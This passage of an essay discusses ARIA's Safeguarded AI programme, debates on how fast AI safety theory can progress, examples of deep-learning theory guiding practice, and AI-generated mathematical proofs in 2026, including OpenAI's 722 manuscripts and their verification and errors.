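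Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet links that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. A programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, provides a good precedent. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA programme, became ARIA's chief executive. In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run Safeguarded AI from the beginning, took over as director.

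Some of the original ambition remains in Ammann's plan. She wants one mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, and expects to return to physical systems as the tools improve. But she suggests that in climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still make wrong predictions, so this aim falls well short of the third belief of 2023.

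Her plan also depends on AI behaving fairly well. A valid proof can be trusted whatever the goals of the AI that wrote it, but AI now also helps draft the models and specifications, which a proof checker cannot verify. Ammann therefore asks how aligned and reliable the AI will be, and whether the programme should assume that leading models stay steerable through 2030. ARIA has funded social scientists to study who should decide which risks are acceptable and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

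### Results, and the move of August 2026

Most of the results so far are preparation. In one project that ARIA highlights, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI with guarantees. The team is now working with companies to build and test such systems. This work is useful, but it is still some distance from an AI that runs a real supply chain with proven guarantees.

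The move in August 2026 changed less than the earlier decisions. According to a note on Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the original beliefs "still hold", the area's whole remit continues for future programmes and small grants, and no active funding was affected. The area did, however, stop being a separate research area with mathematics in its name. ARIA gave no reason beyond the change in its portfolio, so the move is not evidence that it had lost confidence in the mathematics. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes the new area's subject as the scientific, technological and institutional basis for trust between humans and machines. The new area also includes ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate securely and verify one another.

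The Safeguarded AI programme keeps its £59 million and is still accepting proposals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI for proofs that would otherwise be infeasible. The teams will work in eight-week cycles and must state their assumptions about attackers. A separate team will then try to break each system.

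## How fast theory advances, and what AI mathematicians change

ARIA now counts on AI to write proofs that would otherwise take people too long. Whether AI can speed up theory as a whole depends on why theory is slow. One old explanation is that each idea depends on the one before it, so hiring more researchers helps very little.

### Why more researchers might not help

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses this argument to explain why unsafe AI might be built before Friendly AI (FAI). Yudkowsky thought the most likely obstacle to FAI was the "total serial research depth" of a theory of stable self-improvement. He expected this work to be "mathier and more insight-based" than ordinary AI research, in which people could more easily combine many separate pieces. Extra researchers and faster computers would therefore help the builders of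 unsafe AI more, and slower economic growth might help FAI by giving theorists more time. He did not propose a campaign to slow growth, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky.

Suppose each step of a project takes a year of study, which every group has to do for itself, and a year of searching, which several groups can divide among themselves. The table uses invented numbers to compare ten steps that must be done in order with ten parts that people can work on separately.

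| Research groups | Years for ten steps in order | Years for ten separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 1.1 |

A hundred groups finish the separate parts 18 times as fast as one group would, but they only double the speed of the chain.

Yudkowsky also thought that science in general "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. The world seemed to him to have changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite having far more scientists. Chris Hallquist (2013), in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, agreed that extra time is worth more than extra people but doubted that extra people help so little. He thought problems get harder as a field solves the easy ones, and a growing workforce keeps progress steady. Yudkowsky accepted that this might describe the chip maker Intel but considered Intel unusual,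 while Hallquist thought it fairly typical.

Hallquist suspected that people give lone geniuses too much credit. Einstein supplied an early piece of the physics behind the atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project needed more than 100,000 people to build one. Scientists also share Nobel Prizes more often than they used to, and single-author papers have almost disappeared. But Hallquist noted that philosophers haven't moved to large teams, because they gain less from working together. This weakens his argument when it is applied to AI safety, since MIRI's problems had more in common with philosophy than with building a bomb.

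The historical record can't easily settle the argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. Hallquist would expect this, but the same pattern would appear if progress depended only on time while the workforce grew. Safety theory has never had a large workforce, so nobody knows how well many people could divide the work. Muehlhauser replied to Hallquist that MIRI would learn this mostly by trying. One answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* points to an interview in which Christiano appears to reject Yudkowsky's claim.

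### Theory and practice in deep learning

Deep learning gives a better record of how theory and engineering advance together, because researchers have worked on both for decades. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Although they are theorists arguing for their own field, they concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of deep learning and that most training methods came from trial and error.

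There is at least one clear case of theory guiding engineering. Before training a network, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. A good learning rate for a small network is often a bad one for a large network, for the following reason:

1. A unit adds up signals from the n units in the layer before it. The weights start out random, so positive and negative signals mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as √n.
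2. Training adjusts those weights in a coordinated way. The effects of the adjustments add up instead of canceling, so their sum grows as n.
3. If a layer becomes 100 times wider, the original sum becomes 10 times larger, but the effect of one adjustment becomes 100 times larger. The old learning rate can then make training unstable.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to rescale the starting weights and the learning rate as a network becomes wider. Their analysis of infinitely wide networks showed that every workable choice either leaves the network's internal features frozen during training or lets them keep developing. Developers want the second outcome for most tasks.

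Yang and colleagues (2022) then used this result to tune small models and carry the settings over to large ones. With settings from a 13-million-parameter model, they beat the published results of BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings from a 40-million-parameter model, they beat the published results of a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. That tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model.

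This passes the test of theory coming first, since the mathematics led people to a procedure they would probably not have found by guessing. But the procedure reduced the computation needed to tune an existing kind of model rather than producing a new kind. Simon and colleagues add that the theory describes networks in the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths developers use.

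The linear scaling rule is an example of engineers using a method before theorists had properly explained it. Developers average over a batch of training examples before each adjustment to a model, and under the rule they double the learning rate when they double the batch size. In 2017 a team at Facebook used the rule to train a standard image classifier in an hour by spreading very large batches over 256 chips.

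The rule works because one large step can have the same effect as two small ones. Two small batches with average gradients g₁ and g₂ (the directions that reduce the error) move the weights by ηg₁ + ηg₂, where η is the learning rate. One double-sized batch at twice the rate moves them by 2η × (g₁ + g₂)/2, which is the same, provided that the first small step barely changes the second gradient. Theorists later derived the rule more carefully by treating training as a continuous random process. This approach also gave a different rule for the adaptive methods that most language models use. For those, the learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size, so four times the batch calls for twice the learning rate, not four times. The explanation came late, but people could use it to tell where the original rule would stop working.

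### How far the theory has come

Some of the best recent results explain patterns that experimenters noticed. One concerns sharpness, a measure of how steeply the error curves around the current weights. Suppose a single weight w has error ½sw², where s is the sharpness. Each adjustment multiplies w by (1 − ηs), where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so w overshoots zero but gets closer to it each time. If s is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and w moves further from zero each time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

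In 2021 researchers found that when real networks train on all their data at once, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Theorists have since shown how the swings push the weights toward flatter regions, and their equations closely match experiments. But they still can't explain in general why sharpness rises toward 2/η.

Scaling laws, the field's most valuable regularity, also lack an agreed explanation. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can reliably predict a scaling law's exponent from the data and architecture in realistic settings.

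Simon and colleagues hope that a mature theory will help with safety, and they have a reasonable case that it would make large models easier to describe and regulate. But the emerging theory predicts average behavior and mostly does not try to prove bounds on the worst case. The average is enough for a developer who wants to know the next model's loss, but someone worried about a rare disaster needs the worst case, and Li and Teng's calculation for trained predictors showed that the two can be far apart. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to be too low-level to explain by itself what a network's features mean, so it would not reveal what an AI values. They want to combine it with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks.

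### What AI systems have proved

AI may change these rates of progress, and mathematics is where it has advanced furthest. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results by Astra on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten have complete proofs in Lean.

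Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a larger result that followed in September, when 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". The agents took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI, and follow-up prompts based on their intermediate results guided the group that succeeded. Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

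On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, again from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and of a weakened form of the Riemann Hypothesis. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so most of them needed much less computation than Navier–Stokes.

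By late November, about 42% of the papers' main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers depend on ordinary review, most of which had not happened when the papers came out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

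OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 changed manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, a share that reflects only the errors found within about a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalized proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

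Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other mathematicians had trouble navigating the index. If an expert needed a month for each of the 372 groups, reviewing them all would take 31 years of work. AI has produced these proofs faster than people can absorb them, so human review is now the slow step for results without a Lean proof.

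The success rate is also hard to judge. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show much more about what it can't do.

### Proving a theorem and finding the right definition

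A Lean proof can't show that the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask, just as a proof that a program meets its specification can't show that the specification matches what people wanted. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that people still have to examine a result's assumptions and importance. Some of OpenAI's 14 revisions corrected statements and hypotheses as well as proofs.

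Most of the celebrated results answered questions that mathematicians had already stated. When the Clay Mathematics Institute published its prize problem on Navier–Stokes in 2000, it specified what would count as a solution. For the problems about values, people are still looking for the right definitions. Much of the achievement of logical induction was the definition itself, and before it existed there was no theorem for an AI to prove.

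It is less clear whether AI can supply the ideas. Scientific American reports that Astra's key step on the soficity problem, a question about whether finite structures can approximate every infinite group of symmetries, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary." The magazine credits the model's patience in fitting pieces together rather than a profound conceptual leap. That patience is still very valuable, since people had not combined those ideas themselves.

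The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to interpret. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method. OpenAI denied this, but says it began work after hearing a rumor that it later connected with the two mathematicians. Even from a rumor, a research group can learn that a problem may be solvable, which helps it decide what to work on.

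There is some weak evidence, however, that AI can already find some questions worth answering. Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the problems in the October release, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to *Scientific American* on this point. Even if the mathematicians are right, finding a specific question within an established theory is easier than finding the concepts for a new theory.

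This limits how much faster proofs can make a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 30 proving theorems and 70 choosing questions, trying definitions and working out what the results mean. If proving becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.3 weeks and the project takes 70.3. The overall gain is:

1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/100) ≈ 1.4

Instant proofs would save hardly any more time. To make the project ten times faster, AI would also have to do the other 70 weeks of work in 9.7 weeks, about seven times faster. The overall gain depends heavily on the share of the work that originally went into proofs. For the seL4 kernel, where proofs and proof tools took most of the effort, the gain would be about eightfold.

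The calculation assumes that proving and defining are separate jobs, but theorists often discover that a definition is bad by proving something absurd from it. Several proposals for a shutdown button failed this way. An AI that found such failures within an hour would let theorists discard bad definitions much sooner, which might also shorten the 70 weeks. People would still have to decide which consequences are unacceptable, and to think of the next proposal if AI could not.

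### AI systems as researchers

AI research is a harder test than mathematics because much of it has no proof checker. Cunningham and colleagues collect the evidence from 2025 and 2026. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. In one study, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. Another study followed four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

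Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether AI's help with research is enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their estimate multiplies three numbers:

1. The return to research is about 1. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1% rise in effort has gone with about a 1% rise in efficiency.
2. The return to capability is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index. This is the number they know least about.
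3. For the return to efficiency, they reuse their slope for compute, 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, so each additional point of capability has to increase research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had no clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or an increase of about 9%. The product is then about 0.6, well below 1. It plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k.

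Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would mean a return of only about 4% per point. But the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that AI was not sustaining its own acceleration over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

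The paper also explains why progress might come in spurts. AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with tasks like designing a new architecture, where a proper test takes many. Suppose two processes each use half of a developer's compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total efficiency only about doubles, because the other process now uses nearly all the compute. Some tasks can also improve only so much. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

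### Whether safety theory gains as much as capability

The same reasoning suggests that AI will speed up work on capability more than safety theory. To make a model more capable, a researcher can give an AI a benchmark and let it try thousands of changes, but no benchmark measures whether a definition of corrigibility is right. An AI might write a hundred plausible proposals in an afternoon, but someone would have to read them. With the 722 manuscripts, reading quickly became the slow step even though many of the proofs were machine-checked.

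Theorists, however, have the advantage of not needing to wait for large training runs. Capability research depends heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If chips for experiments run short, AI might speed up pure theory more than capability research. Some safety work is also easy to check, including proofs about software and about proposed definitions. And if Karnofsky was right that advanced AI systems are better to experiment on, safety researchers can replace some theory with experiments.

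The argument about serial steps also changes when the researcher is a machine. Hiring a thousand people does not shorten the year each of them needs to understand the previous step, but an AI that thinks faster than a person can understand it in less time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* accepts that limits on parallel work could slow or even prevent runaway progress after AI automates research, but adds that each copy of an AI might improve its research judgment much more quickly than people do. Limits on the number of useful researchers would matter less if each researcher kept getting better.

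If an adequate theory of safety is further away than advanced AI, speeding up both kinds of research equally would still leave the theory arriving later. Suppose advanced AI is 10 years away at today's pace and the theory is 20 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times faster, advanced AI arrives after 3.3 years and the theory after 6.7. If theory becomes only 1.4 times faster, it takes about 14 years. For the theory to arrive first, AI would have to speed it up more than twice as much as capability research. Nobody has measured either speed-up well enough to know whether that is happening. Developers could also change the result by giving safety research more of their AI's time or by delaying the next model.
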